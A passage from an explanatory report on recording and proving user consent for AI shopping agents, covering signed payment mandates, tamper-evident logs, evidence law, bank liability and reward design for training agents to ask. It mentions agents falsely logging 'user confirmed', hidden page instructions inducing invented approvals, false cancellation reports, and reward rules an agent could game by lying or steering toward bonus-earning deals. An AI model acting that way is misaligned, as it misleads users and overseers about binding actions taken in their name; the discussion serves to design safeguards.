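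Luitel proposes that the provider turn the request into limits that other companies' systems can read, and sign a record linking those limits to the user's account and the particular agent. For the shirt, the limits might be 15 minutes of searching, no purchase, and no giving another agent the power to buy. The user would approve these limits before the agent starts. Luitel also wants a check before each action. This would help the user more than any log, because a shop that could read "no purchase" could refuse the order.

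### How to make a record hard to fake

The record must contain timestamps showing that the user consented after the disclosure and before the agent took the binding action. A company that controls both the clock and the log can enter any time it likes, so an outside service should timestamp important approvals.

A *hash* is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a document. SHA-256, a common method, turns a text of any length into 64 characters, and changing one comma produces a different result. If the record contains the hash of the gym's terms on 1 June, the gym can't later pass off its September terms as the ones the user accepted. Kadaboina points out that the hash is still useful if the link to the terms breaks. Nobody can rebuild the terms from a hash, though, so someone also has to keep a full copy. It is best to hash the text of the terms separately from the whole page,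 because a rotating advertisement would change the page's hash even if the terms stayed the same.

A *digital signature* shows that the holder of a secret key signed exactly this text. Anyone with the matching public key can check it. The signature doesn't prove when the holder signed, or that a person rather than a program was using the key.

An append-only log lets a company add entries but not change old ones without leaving a trace. Each entry's hash covers the hash of the entry before it:

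*h*ₙ = SHA-256(*h*ₙ₋₁, *e*ₙ)

Here *e*ₙ is the text of entry number *n* and *h*ₙ is its hash. If someone changes the user's answer in the fifth entry from "Don't join" to "Join", the entry no longer matches the hash that went into the sixth. Whoever keeps the log could still recompute all the later hashes, and Kadaboina warns that two companies could agree to rewrite a signed history together. He proposes depositing hashes in a ledger that neither company controls. One deposit a day would protect all of that day's records from later changes.

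Finally, the companies need to share one identifier for the transaction. In her or his doctoral research, Luitel followed organizations through years of data-breach records, and whenever an identifier changed, one organization's history split into several incomplete ones. The record of an agent's purchase can split in the same way if the provider has a task number, the shop an order number and the bank a payment number, and no document contains all three.

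### Google's Agent Payments Protocol

In September 2025, Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which combines most of these techniques. Google has since donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys. In April 2026, the alliance announced that it would develop standards for purchases by agents, starting from AP2 and a Mastercard framework (FIDO Alliance, 2026).

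AP2's current version, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, calls every signed permission a mandate, including approval of a single purchase. A *Checkout Mandate* covers what the agent may buy and goes to the shop. A *Payment Mandate* covers the payment and goes to the companies that process it. Either can be *closed*, covering one exact purchase, or *open*, setting limits for a purchase the agent has yet to find.

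When the user is present, a purchase works like this:

1. The agent fills a cart, and the shop signs a checkout that lists the items and the price.
2. A *trusted surface*, such as a wallet app, shows the purchase to the user. AP2 requires this to be ordinary software, not a language model.
3. The user approves, for instance with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs the two closed mandates. Both contain the hash of the shop's checkout, so neither works for a different purchase.
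4. The company that holds the user's card details checks the Payment Mandate and releases a payment token.
5. The shop compares the Checkout Mandate with the cart and takes the payment.
6. The shop and its payment processor each return a signed receipt that contains the hash of the mandate they received.

If the user won't be present for a purchase, they approve limits in advance. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of buying shoes once the price drops below $100. The agent must first repeat back what it thinks the user wants. The user then confirms this and signs two open mandates. These contain the agent's public key, so no other agent can use them, and they should expire as soon as the task allows. When the agent finds the shoes, it signs the closed mandates with its key and sends them with the open ones. The shop checks the purchase against the user's limits.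 If it doesn't recognize a limit, it must treat the check as failed, and it can ask for the user to come back and approve the purchase themselves.

| Document | Who signs it | What it fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Checkout | The shop | The items and the price |
| Closed Checkout Mandate, user present | The user, through the trusted surface | Approval of this exact checkout |
| Closed Payment Mandate, user present | The user, through the trusted surface | The amount, payee and card for this checkout |
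| Open Checkout Mandate | The user, through the trusted surface | The permitted shops and items, and the agent that may buy them |
| Open Payment Mandate | The user, through the trusted surface | Limits such as a price range, permitted cards or dates, and a link to the open Checkout Mandate |
| Closed mandates, user absent | The agent | The exact purchase and payment, tied to the open mandates |
| Receipts | The shop and its payment processor | Whether the purchase succeeded, and which mandate it used |

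AP2 allows the agent's provider to sign with its own key after asking the user, so what is treated as the user's signature may be the provider's. This is simpler to set up, but in a dispute between the user and the provider, the main evidence is the provider's own statement that it asked.

AP2 would have stopped the shirt purchase at any shop that requires mandates, because the user never signed one. It would not have helped at a shop with an ordinary checkout page and a saved card.

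AP2 suits the gym less well. A Payment Mandate has to state the payee, the amount and the card, so a mandate for the $64 due on 15 June would be valid without mentioning the other $429. AP2's limits for a Checkout Mandate cover only shops and items. Developers can add limits such as "no contract longer than a month" or "no injury waiver", but the protocol doesn't define these yet. The gym could include its full terms in the checkout it signs, but if it includes only a link, its signature covers the link and not the terms.

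### Mastercard, Visa and OpenAI

Mastercard developed its Verifiable Intent framework with Google. According to the FIDO Alliance, the framework lets users authorize and control what an agent does for them and is compatible with AP2.

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, introduced in October 2025, is mainly meant to help shops tell genuine shopping agents from malicious bots. The agent signs its requests to the shop's website. The signature is good evidence of which agent placed an order, but it proves little about what the user saw or agreed to.

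OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet resembles AP2 with the user present, because the user has to pass a security check for every purchase. Steele reports that the agent pays with a token and never gets the card number. OpenAI promises that customers keep their existing card protections for eligible disputes. For a gym membership, the record would need to show whether the approval screen mentioned the 12-month term as well as the total.

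These schemes may eventually exchange evidence. McConvey's *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* (2026) reports that the two card networks and Ant International, a payments company, are trying to make their protocols work together. EMVCo, the card industry's technical body, has released a draft framework that would let the companies in a card payment look up what the consumer authorized. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) notes that they don't routinely share this information today. But PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) predicts that no single protocol will win. An agent's provider should therefore keep its own complete record and pass on the parts that each scheme requires.

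### What a signature can't prove

The main objection to all these schemes is that a valid signature doesn't show that the agent understood what the user wanted. Wagman makes this point about AP2, and adds that a signature can't show whether the agent acted in the user's interest or had outside incentives. In her example of the ruined family vacation, a perfect set of signed mandates would confirm only that the user authorized every payment and every seller delivered what the agent had ordered.

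One of AP2's own examples has the same weakness. A user asks for two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. Software can enforce the price limit, but AP2 has no standard limit for "close to the main stage", so the agent has to judge what qualifies. AP2's design allows for the agent choosing badly and relies on the limits to cap the damage, in this case at $1,000.

Kadaboina proposes recording the agent's reasoning as well. He once built a system for a consumer technology company that could show which version of the terms each user had accepted and when. The median user spent less than four seconds on the acceptance screen, so the system could prove that users had accepted the terms but not that they understood them. He argues that agents can do better because they can read every clause. In his protocol, an agent responds to every clause when it accepts the terms.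 Before each later action, it records which clause applies, whether the clause permits the action, and why.

The agent's list of clauses would help someone trace a mistake, because a 12-month term that the agent skipped would be missing from it. But the agent also writes the explanation, and a language model can produce a convincing reason that had little to do with what it did. The record is more useful if it preserves the user's original words, the limits the agent derived from them, and the page the agent read. A bank or a judge can then compare the three and decide whether the agent misunderstood, without relying on its explanation.

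### Proof in court and under the GDPR

In US courts, whoever relies on an electronic agreement has to show that it is genuine. UETA allows proof in any manner, including evidence that a security procedure worked. Two California rulings show how much detail a court may require. In *Ruiz v. Moss Bros. Auto Group* (2014), the court refused to enforce an arbitration agreement because a manager stated that an employee had signed it electronically but didn't explain how she knew the signature was his. In *Espejo v. Southern California Permanente Medical Group* (2016), the court accepted the employer's evidence, which described the private username and password that the signer needed and the date, time and internet address that the employer's system had recorded.

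Evidence like that in *Espejo* is less convincing once people give their passwords to agents. A login then shows only that either the user or the agent signed. A separate fingerprint check on the user's phone, which the agent can't pass by itself, is much better evidence that the user signed.

The record also has to reproduce the screen the user saw. SimpliSafe lost part of its case because it couldn't prove which of two buttons its customers had pressed. Since 2017, the US federal rules of evidence have let a qualified person certify in writing that a system produces accurate records, or that a copy's hash matches the original's. A company can therefore often authenticate a well-kept log without calling an engineer to testify.

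The GDPR similarly requires a business that relies on consent to use personal data to be able to demonstrate that the person consented. The European Data Protection Board suggests keeping information about the session, a description of how the site obtained consent at the time, and a copy of what the person saw. Showing that the website is correctly configured is not enough. If an agent clicked "Accept all" while looking up a train timetable, the site's log would look the same as for a human visitor, even though the user never agreed to anything. A business that knows agents visit its site can't safely treat such a log as proof of consent.

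ISO/IEC TS 27560, a 2023 technical specification, provides a common structure for consent records. Its fields identify the person, the notice they saw, the purposes, the data and the companies involved, and they list events such as giving or withdrawing consent. It also describes a receipt that the person can keep. The specification is voluntary and covers only personal data, so it has no field for a price or a waiver. Two of its ideas are still worth copying for purchases, namely giving the user a copy of the record and adding a withdrawal as a new entry.

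### The AI AGENT Act

No US statute yet sets general rules for what an agent must record. Senator Mark Warner introduced the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (S. 5051) on 21 July 2026, and the Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee. Warner was its only listed sponsor, and the bill does not appear to have advanced since.

The bill would give people a right to use agents on large online platforms. According to Luitel, it would generally require such agents to keep real-time records of what they do for users, and require their authority to be documented, limited and revocable. It would also direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to identify or develop standards for verifying that a user gave an agent authority and for keeping auditable records. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) adds that agents' providers would have to register with the FTC and users could not waive the agents'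 duties.

A discussion draft that the U.S. Senate sponsor released in June gives more detail. Under the draft:

- the agent must show the user its records on request, except any that the user has told it to delete
- the user must have an easy way to revoke the agent's authority, and the platform must learn of this promptly
- the agent may pass its authority to another company's agent only with the user's express, specific and revocable permission
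- the agent may use the user's data only as reasonably necessary for the service, and never for advertising or profiling

The draft has two gaps. It covers only agents that deal with large platforms, defined as those with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in a month, so an agent that only fills in a local gym's form might not have to keep records. Luitel also points out that the introduced bill doesn't expressly require evidence that connects the records of different companies. In the shirt example, the agent's provider already had an accurate log, so a duty to keep one would not have settled the dispute.

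### How much to keep

A complete log of an agent's work can be useful in a dispute, because nobody knows in advance which details will matter. The dispute over a chatbot's 80 percent discount, for instance, could depend on the whole conversation. But a shopping agent may also have read the user's calendar, email and medical history, so a complete log would be a detailed account of the user's life that hackers could steal or the other side in a lawsuit could demand.

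The agent should record only the facts that support the consent. If it mentioned a waiver more prominently because it found a physiotherapy appointment in the user's calendar, the record should include the words it showed the user but not the appointment. If the user passed a fingerprint check, the agent should record that they passed but not store the fingerprint.

To keep less data, the provider can put a hash of the full conversation in the permanent record and leave an encrypted copy of the conversation with the user. If the user produces the conversation later, the hash shows whether anyone has changed it. The program should add random characters to a short text before hashing it, because otherwise anyone could hash "yes" and "no" and see which one matches. AP2 requires this precaution. A user who expects to lose a dispute can delete the conversation, so the disclosure, the question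 and the answer should stay in the provider's record.

AP2 doesn't specify how long to keep the evidence, and the right period depends on the deal. For an $18 water filter, the record can be deleted once the periods for returns and card disputes have passed, usually within a few months. For the gym contract, the provider has reason to keep the main record until the time limit for contract claims runs out, which for a written contract is generally four years in California and six in New York. Records of searches that led to no purchase can be deleted within weeks. The GDPR lets people demand that a company delete their data, except data the company needs for legal claims.

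Each party should see only what concerns it:

- The user can read the whole record and keep a copy.
- The gym gets the approval, the signed waiver and the details on the form. It does not need to know which other gyms the agent considered. AP2 handles this by revealing only the limits that a shop has to check, so a shop can confirm that it is on the user's list without seeing the other names.
- The bank gets the payment approval, and the disclosure if the user disputes the charge.
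- The provider's staff can open the record for a dispute or an audit, and the system logs each time they do.

### Why the agent shouldn't write its own record

An agent that misread the gym's page will also misdescribe it in the log. If it never asked the user, it may still write "user confirmed", because that is how such tasks usually end. Hidden instructions on a web page could also lead it to invent an approval. AP2 treats every language model in the system as a potential attacker, on the view that preventing such attacks is currently infeasible.

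The important entries should therefore come from ordinary software and the other parties. The browser can save the page, the trusted surface can record what it displayed and which button the user pressed, and the gym can send a signed confirmation. The agent's notes are still useful for finding out why something went wrong, as long as the record labels them as the agent's.

The user's copy of the record can be the most important one. Jake Moffatt had saved a screenshot of the chatbot's answer about bereavement fares, while Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about its chatbot. Without the screenshot, Moffatt might have had only their memory of what the chatbot promised.

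### The record for the gym

In the example record below, the user has accepted the membership, passed the understanding check and signed the waiver on their phone. The names, times and shortened hashes are invented.

| Field | Entry | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction identifier | EG-7F31-0601, also sent to the gym and the card company | Provider's software |
| Principal | Account 20418; fingerprint check passed on the user's phone | Trusted surface |
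| Agent | Provider, product, model version and public key | Provider's software |
| Request | "sign me up for the free trial at the gym near my office"; 1 June 2026, 12:02:10 | Chat log |
| Limits | One gym; no charges or waiver without per-action approval; expires 2 June | Agent's draft, which the user approved on the trusted surface |
| Counterparty | Legal name and address of the company that runs Elm Street Gym | Gym's terms |
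| Terms | Full copy of the version dated 4 May; hash 9f3c…a21e | Browser capture |
| Sign-up page | Image and text at 12:05:31; hash of the text 51b8…07dd | Browser capture |
| Disclosure | The exact message shown at 12:06:02, with the $493 total, the 12 months, the waiver and the arbitration clause | Trusted surface |
| Unverified facts | Whether cancelling during the trial avoids the charges; the user saw this warning | Trusted surface |
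| Commission | None from this gym | Provider's accounts |
| Question | "Do you want me to sign you up for the 12-month membership on these terms?" | Trusted surface |
| Options | "Join for at least $493", "Don't join", "Look for another trial"; equal size, none preselected | Trusted surface |
| Answer | "Join for at least $493", pressed at 12:07:48 | Trusted surface |
| Understanding check | Asked for the cost and length; the user answered "About $500 over a year" | Chat log |
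| Waiver | The gym's own wording, signed by the user at 12:10:05 | User's phone |
| Final check | Price and terms unchanged at 12:10:30; both hashes match | Provider's software |
| Action | Form submitted once at 12:10:33 with the user's name, email address and card token | Browser log |
| Result | Membership number and a copy of the contract | Gym's confirmation |
| Payment | Nothing charged on 1 June; $64 due on 15 June, then $39 a month | Gym's confirmation |
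| Agent's notes | Why it chose this gym and which clauses it read | Agent |
| Later events | None yet; changes, cancellation and complaints become new entries | Provider's software |
| Integrity | Hash of the previous entry, provider's signature and an outside timestamp | Provider's software and timestamp service |
| Access and deletion | Full copy sent to the user; deletion date set from the time limit for contract claims | Provider's software |

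If the user tells the bank in September that they asked only for a free trial, the request field supports that claim. The disclosure and the answer show that they learned of the membership about four minutes later and chose it. If the agent had skipped the question, those two fields would be empty, and the user could show that the provider had no approval for the $493.

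## Changed terms, withdrawal and mistaken orders

The agent submitted the gym form less than three minutes after the user pressed "Join for at least $493", having first checked that the terms had not changed. Many agents will wait much longer between getting consent and acting. EMVCo's draft framework for card payments by agents focuses on purchases where "intent needs to be managed over time", according to Digital Transactions' *EMVCo's Effort to Reinforce Trust in Card-Based Agentic Commerce* (2026). The longer the wait, the more likely that the deal or the user's wishes have changed.

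### When an earlier yes stops covering the act

An approval covers the deal the user saw. Five kinds of change can take an order outside it:

- *A higher price*, including new delivery charges or fees.
- *A substitute item*, even one the shop calls equivalent. A filter in the wrong size is useless at any price.
- *A different seller*, who may have a worse returns policy and will receive the user's address.
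- *New terms*, such as a longer commitment or a waiver.
- *Elapsed time*. A user who approved a hotel in March may have dropped the trip by May, although nothing on the hotel's page has changed.

If the agent asked again about every change, it would interrupt the user over differences as small as 12 cents of tax. US bank-transfer rules suggest a way to avoid this. When a recurring payment varies, the company collecting it should give the customer 10 days' notice of the amount. Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* explains that the company may let customers choose to be notified only when the payment differs from the previous one by more than a certain amount, or falls outside limits they set.

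An agent can offer a similar tolerance by letting the user set a maximum price increase and a time limit for each approval. The agent goes ahead if the total has risen by no more than the maximum, the approval has not expired, and nothing else the user was told has changed for the worse. Otherwise it asks again and shows the old and new terms together. The tolerance should cover only money, because other terms, such as waivers, can't sensibly be given a numerical limit.

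The agent should measure a price rise from the last price the user approved, not the last price it paid. Suppose the user approves an $18 water filter with a 10 percent tolerance. If the agent compares each order with the one before, five rises of 10 percent take the price to $28.99 without the agent asking the user. If it compares each order with the approved $18, it asks at the second rise.

In the gym example, suppose the user has set a tolerance of $10 and 24 hours, and the final check finds that the monthly fee has gone up from $39 to $42. The $3 rise looks small enough, but it adds $36 over 12 months. The agent should write:

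> The gym now charges $42 a month instead of $39, so the minimum you would pay has risen from the $493 you approved to $529. The other terms are the same. Do you still want to join?

If the gym had instead cut its joining fee to $20, the agent could sign up and report the saving. If the gym had also lengthened the contract to 18 months, the agent would have to ask first. The agent should check the terms of any lower price, since cheaper air fares, for example, are often nonrefundable.

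### When the user says stop

An agent needs a clear yes before it acts, but it should pause even if the user only says "wait" or "hang on", because an unnecessary pause usually does little harm.

Suppose a user asks an agent to arrange a weekend in Lisbon, and the agent passes the flights to one outside agent and the restaurants to another. By the time the user writes "stop", the airline has issued a ticket, a hotel is holding a room for free until 6 p.m., two restaurants have the user's phone number, and a search for a rental car is still running. The agent should end the car search, release the room and withdraw both outside agents' permission to book or spend.

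The agent should ask before cancelling the flight, and tell the user the cost and deadline for cancelling. Cancelling is itself a binding action because it may forfeit the fare, and the user didn't clearly approve that by saying "stop". The agent can cancel the restaurant bookings and request deletion of the phone number, but it can't make anyone who has seen the number forget it. It should give the user a list of who still holds which details.

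Telling everyone involved that consent has been withdrawn is harder than stopping one program. Under agency law, a principal can end an agent's actual authority by telling the agent, but a business that reasonably believed in that authority may continue to rely on it until the business learns that it has ended. Jenkins and colleagues point out that a single agent may combine a model, plugins and sub-agents from different companies, and that effective oversight requires both the power to intervene and enough information to know when. A user who has a stop button but can't see the restaurant agent lacks both. Jenkins and colleagues want companies to settle who may suspend or revoke an approval, and when the duty to intervene or compensate passes from one company to the next.

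The agent's provider is in the best position to coordinate this, because its consent record should show who received permission or data. It can:

1. stop its own agent from starting anything new
2. cancel the payment tokens and mandates, so that a company that never reads the notice can't charge the user
3. send each company a notice with the shared transaction identifier
4. show the user who has confirmed and who hasn't.

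The agent should report a booking as cancelled only after the provider confirms it, since agents sometimes report cancellations that never happened. Authorization tokens should also expire quickly, in case a notice withdrawing consent doesn't arrive.

Banks have started to put the risk of a missed revocation notice on customers. Wells Fargo's new terms, in force since 24 November 2026, make customers responsible for "properly and timely revoking any authorization" given to an agent. *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (Faisal, 2026) reports that customers must also keep evidence of the revocation and stay responsible for the agent until the bank hears about it. According to *Bankerna* (Colliander, 2026), a round-up of the new terms, a spokesperson said that customers can give and withdraw permission outside the bank's systems, so the bank can't always see this.

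That is a good reason for requiring notice, but a weaker one for making customers keep the proof, which few will think to do. Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, raised a harder case, in which the customer can prove they told the agent to stop and it carried on anyway. A provider could spare its users much of this trouble by notifying the bank itself and giving the user a dated copy.

A customer can't stop every payment, even with prompt notice. Wells Fargo can't stop a paper check that the payee has already cashed. To stop a recurring electronic payment, a customer has to tell the bank at least three business days before it is due. If the gym were drawing on a bank account, the user would have to notify the bank by 10 June to block the $64 payment on 15 June. The user would still owe whatever the contract requires.

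### Escaping a mistaken order under UETA

Section 10 of UETA gives people a way out of some mistakes they make with a machine. Suppose a shopper types 1,000 instead of 100 into a website's order form. The shopper can undo the order if the website offered no way to prevent or correct the error, and if on discovering it the shopper:

- promptly tells the seller about the error and that they did not intend to be bound
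- takes reasonable steps to return the goods, or destroys them if the seller asks
- has not used the goods or received any benefit from them.

Under Arizona Legislature's *Effect of change or error*, the seller can't remove this right in its terms. But according to the official comment in Colorado Revised Statutes' *Effect of change or error*, the right no longer applies if the seller shows a confirmation screen that repeats the order, because the shopper then has an opportunity to correct it.

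Some writers think section 10 also covers mistakes by the shopper's own agent. The Future of Privacy Forum writes that people may avoid an agent's transactions if they had no chance to prevent or correct an error. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) takes a similar view, adding that providers can't disclaim the rule and that a customer who passes up a chance to correct an error has arguably ratified the purchase.

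The text of the statute does not support their reading. It covers only mistakes that people make themselves when dealing with "the electronic agent of another person", and the gym user's agent is not the gym's. The official comment calls an electronic agent's own error a "system error" and leaves it mainly to the law of mistake, which would rarely help the gym user. A user could argue that the agent belongs to its provider, and so to "another person". That might undo the user's instruction to the provider, but it is hard to see how it would undo the order the gym received. Both organisations' advice to build in a confirmation step is still sound.

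A different part of section 10 may help more. If the parties have agreed on a security procedure for detecting errors and only one follows it, that party can avoid the effect of an error the procedure would have caught. According to the official comment, this covers machine errors too. A payment protocol that requires shops to check each order against the user's limits could count as such a procedure. If a shop agreed to the protocol but skipped the check and sold the £250 shoes to a user with a $100 limit, it might lose the sale. No court appears to have considered this.

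### Withdrawal and cancellation rights

EU law gives consumers much more protection from an agent's mistakes, because they can withdraw from most online contracts within 14 days without giving a reason. The period starts on delivery for goods and on the date of the contract for services.

Since 19 June 2026, businesses that sell through a website or app have also had to provide an online withdrawal function. It must be easy to find throughout the withdrawal period and carry the words "withdraw from contract here" or something equally clear. The consumer identifies the contract and confirms with a second button, and the business then sends an acknowledgement with the date and time. With the user's permission, an agent could complete the consumer's steps in seconds.

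The right doesn't cover custom-made goods, hotel rooms booked for particular dates or, generally, flights, so it would not have helped Wagman's family with its ruined vacation. In a 2023 case about the learning platform Sofatutor, the EU's Court of Justice held that a customer whose free trial turns into a paid subscription gets only one withdrawal period, provided the business clearly disclosed the later price at the start. Otherwise the customer gets a second one when the paid period begins. It is an open question whether a price that only the agent saw counts as disclosed.

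US law gives no general right to return an online purchase. Some states allow a short cooling-off period for particular contracts, commonly gym memberships. For these, the period is generally three business days in New York and five in California. These rights also apply regardless of who made the mistake. But if the membership began on 1 June and the user first learns of it from the $64 charge on 15 June, both deadlines will have passed, though a European user could still withdraw that day. An agent should therefore confirm every binding action to the user immediately and include the last date to cancel.

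State and city laws that make subscriptions easy to cancel online are less useful here. They make it simpler to stop a renewal but generally don't release a customer from a minimum term.

### What counts as an unauthorized payment

If the user can't undo the contract, they may try to recover the money through their bank. US law protects consumers against unauthorized payments, but it defines "unauthorized" differently depending on the payment method.

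Regulation E covers debit cards and most electronic transfers from consumer accounts. A transfer is unauthorized if someone other than the customer initiates it without actual authority and the customer gets no benefit from it. Customers who report a lost or stolen login within two business days of learning of the loss or theft lose at most $50. After that, the limit rises to $500, and customers who wait more than 60 days after the relevant statement may be liable for all later losses.

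If an agent joins a gym without permission, the payment seems to fit this definition, since the agent had no actual authority. But as Colliander explains, if the customer gave someone access to the account, that person's transfers don't count as unauthorized until the customer tells the bank that the person no longer has permission. No court or regulator has decided whether an AI agent is such a person. If it isn't a person, the bank can argue that the customer made the payment with a tool. Either argument favours the bank when the agent has made a mistake. The customer has a better case if a thief hijacked the agent, because the thief then arguably initiated the transfer.

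Federal law caps a credit card customer's losses from unauthorized use at $50, and card networks often waive even that. But a charge is authorized if the person who made it had actual, implied or apparent authority, and a user who gave an agent the card has done much to create the appearance of authority. Customers can also dispute charges for goods that never arrived or were not as agreed, but that doesn't help if the shop delivered exactly what the agent ordered. Chargebacks, the card networks' procedure for reversing payments, have much the same limits.

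Businesses have less protection because Regulation E doesn't cover their accounts. For payment orders such as wires, a bank and its customer can agree on a commercially reasonable security procedure. If the bank follows it in good faith, the order generally binds the customer even if nobody authorized it, as Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) explains. A company that gives an agent the credentials for that procedure will usually bear the loss from an unauthorized order.

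### What banks and card networks did in autumn 2026

American banks first restricted agents and then rewrote their terms. In October, Citi said it did not let third-party agents log into customers' accounts or carry out transactions. Bank of America limited their access to deposits until it had worked out who is liable for payments that AI authorizes, and wanted a human to approve money leaving an account. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) also reports that US banks had told regulators they were worried that agents could move customers' idle deposits into products that pay more interest.

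JPMorgan Chase changed its terms on 27 October so that customers who give an outside AI access bear all the losses, even from actions they never intended. Citi followed in November with terms that hold customers responsible even if someone hacks the AI tool. PNC and Citizens took similar positions.

Wells Fargo's summary, *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), states that requests through an AI tool "may be treated as if they came directly from you". Faisal quotes stronger wording from the agreement itself, which deems an agent's instructions "initiated and authorized directly by you, without further verification". Colliander reports that customers are responsible even when the agent exceeds its mandate.

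The banks have a point, because they can't see what the customer told the agent. But Citi's new terms don't apply to its own AI agents, and banks that depend on cheap deposits gain from making rival agents look dangerous. The terms also can't override the law, which Wells Fargo and JPMorgan both acknowledge in theirs. Consumers can't sign away their rights under the statute behind Regulation E, so if a court finds a transfer unauthorized, the $50 limit still applies. Regulators were reportedly examining whether the banks' policies treat customers unfairly (PYMNTS, *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies*, 2026).

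Card companies have been more welcoming. Goodwin reports that Visa requires companies offering agent payments to register and to establish a defensible chain of authorization, which includes verifying the user's instruction. In November, Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* identified American Express as the only card provider that protected customers against incorrect AI purchases. Kiplinger also reports that Aaron Painter, who runs the identity-verification company Nametag, recommends giving the agent a separate account with a limited balance. This caps the loss regardless of who is liable.

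### How to divide the loss

Mike Lozanoff, JPMorgan's head of merchant services, told Payments Dive that "the rules here are not fully formed yet" for an agent that buys something nobody requested. The Consumer Bankers Association, the bank lobby group, agrees that there may be gaps in the statutes on card and bank payments but does not call for immediate new regulation (*CBA Releases White Paper Examining Agentic AI*). Without new rules, users will mostly bear the loss. At a banking conference in November, a New York enforcement attorney argued that AI providers should pay when their software exceeds its instructions (PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026)).

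| Who pays for the agent's mistake | What they would have reason to do | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The user, as under the banks' new terms | Give agents small budgets and little access | Users can't inspect or repair the software, and those who can have less reason to |
| The agent's provider | Enforce limits and ask before risky purchases | It may ask about everything, just to have a yes on file, and a small developer may be unable to pay |
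| The card issuer, as with American Express | Admit only reliable agents and check limits before paying | Some users will blame the agent for purchases they regret |
| The shop | Read the limits it receives and query odd orders | An honest shop pays for a stranger's faulty software, and may block agents altogether |

It makes more sense to charge whoever failed to make a check they controlled. The provider would pay if its agent exceeded a limit or skipped a required question. A shop that received the limit and ignored it would bear the loss, as would a bank that paid after learning of a revocation. The user would pay for a deal they had approved after an accurate disclosure. This would give each party a reason to make the checks that only it can make.

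It works only if someone can prove what happened, and the user usually has the least access to the records. The provider should therefore have to produce a record of the user's approval or cover the loss, which would also discourage poor record-keeping. This rule doesn't cover cases where the agent obeys every limit but chooses badly, such as booking the hotel in Queens for a conference in lower Manhattan. Providers could refund small losses of this kind up to a published amount, much as shops accept returns, and leave users to bear the rest.

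If the gym user's consent record contains no approval, the provider should pay whatever it costs to get the user out of the contract.

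## Making the agent ask: training, instructions and enforced limits

A provider that had to pay for every gym contract its agent signed without approval would want the agent to ask reliably. The provider can train the model to ask, give it written instructions to ask, or add an *execution gate*, which is ordinary software outside the model that blocks an action until its conditions are met.

Training makes the agent more likely to ask, even in situations nobody wrote a rule for, but doesn't guarantee that it will. Instructions take a minute to change and can suit a single user, but the model may misread or lose them. A gate that every payment must pass through can guarantee that none goes out without an approval on file, but not that the user understood the deal.

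### Turning consent into training examples

Models learn this kind of behaviour partly from examples and partly from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and a scoring program rewards the better attempts. Examples that differ in one detail are useful because the model has to learn which detail changes the right action:

- The water filter costs $18 and the mandate allows $25. The agent buys it without asking.
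- The same filter comes only as a 12-month subscription. The agent asks.
- The user has read the gym's terms and pressed "Join for at least $493". The agent submits the form and doesn't ask again.
- The gym raises its fee beyond the user's tolerance after that. The agent asks again.
- A web page states that the user has already agreed. The agent ignores the statement and asks the user.

Reinforcement learning also needs a simulated shop and a simulated user who sometimes refuses. If the simulated user always says yes, the model can learn to treat asking as a formality.

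Ordinary software can do much of the scoring by comparing the terms the agent accepted with the terms the user approved, and the agent's final report with the shop's order. Scoring whether a question was necessary is harder, because someone has to label each case and people disagree about when they want an agent to check with them.

### A scoring rule with numbers

Suppose a developer scores each task like this:

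| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| The task ends as the user wanted, with any required approval | +10 |
| The agent asks for a required approval | +5 |
| The agent asks an unnecessary question | −2 |
| The agent takes a binding action without a required approval | −50 |
| The executed terms differ from the approved ones | −50 |
| The agent's report of what it did is false | −50 |

A task can end the way the user wanted even if the user declines the deal. If training rewarded only completed purchases, the agent would learn to talk users into saying yes.

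If 10 of 100 tasks require approval, an agent that asks only on those 10 earns 1,000 points for the tasks and 50 for the questions, for a total of 1,050. An agent that always asks earns the same 1,050 but loses 180 for its 90 unnecessary questions, ending with 870. An agent that never asks earns 900 on the routine tasks and loses 500 on the 10 that require approval, ending with 400.

Small changes to the rule produce a different winner:

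| Scoring rule | Never asks | Always asks | Asks when required |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full rule | 400 | 870 | **1,050** |
| The same, but any question earns 5 points and none costs anything | 400 | **1,500** | 1,050 |
| Only 10 points per purchase and −2 per question | **1,000** | 800 | 980 |

The last row assumes that users approve every purchase. If they refused some, the agents that ask would fall further behind.

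The agent is often unsure whether it needs approval. If *q* is the chance that it does, then under the full rule asking earns 15*q* + 8(1 − *q*) on average and acting earns 10(1 − *q*) − 50*q*. Asking is better whenever *q* is above 2/67, or about 3 percent. If users complain about interruptions and the developer raises the penalty for an unnecessary question from 2 points to 20, the threshold rises to about 24 percent. An agent that estimates a 20 percent chance that the gym contract needs approval will then sign it without asking.

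The 5-point bonus also gives the agent a reason to choose deals that need approval, which earn 15 points instead of 10. It might prefer the gym with the contract to the gym with a free trial. The bonus may help early in training, when the model hardly ever asks, but the developer can remove it later. Without it, the three agents score 400, 820 and 1,000, so they still rank in the right order.

The scoring program should use the shop's records to detect unapproved purchases. If it relied on the agent's report, an agent that had bought something without permission would score better by lying about it.

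### Experiments in training models to ask

Several research groups have trained models to ask fewer and better questions. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) used 500 training examples from simulated retail customer service. A question earned a reward if the answer raised the model's estimated probability of the correct result, and an unnecessary question scored lower than asking nothing. The average number of questions fell from 4.2 to 1.3 per task.

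*Asking What Matters* (2026) describes CLARITI, a small model trained to ask about unclear software tasks. It matched GPT-5 while asking 41 percent fewer questions. Training rewarded questions about information that affects whether the task succeeds and that users can realistically provide. The second condition also matters for consent, because nearly all users can say whether they want to pay $493 but few can judge whether an indemnity clause is acceptable. The experiment allowed only one round of questions, and a language model judged the results.

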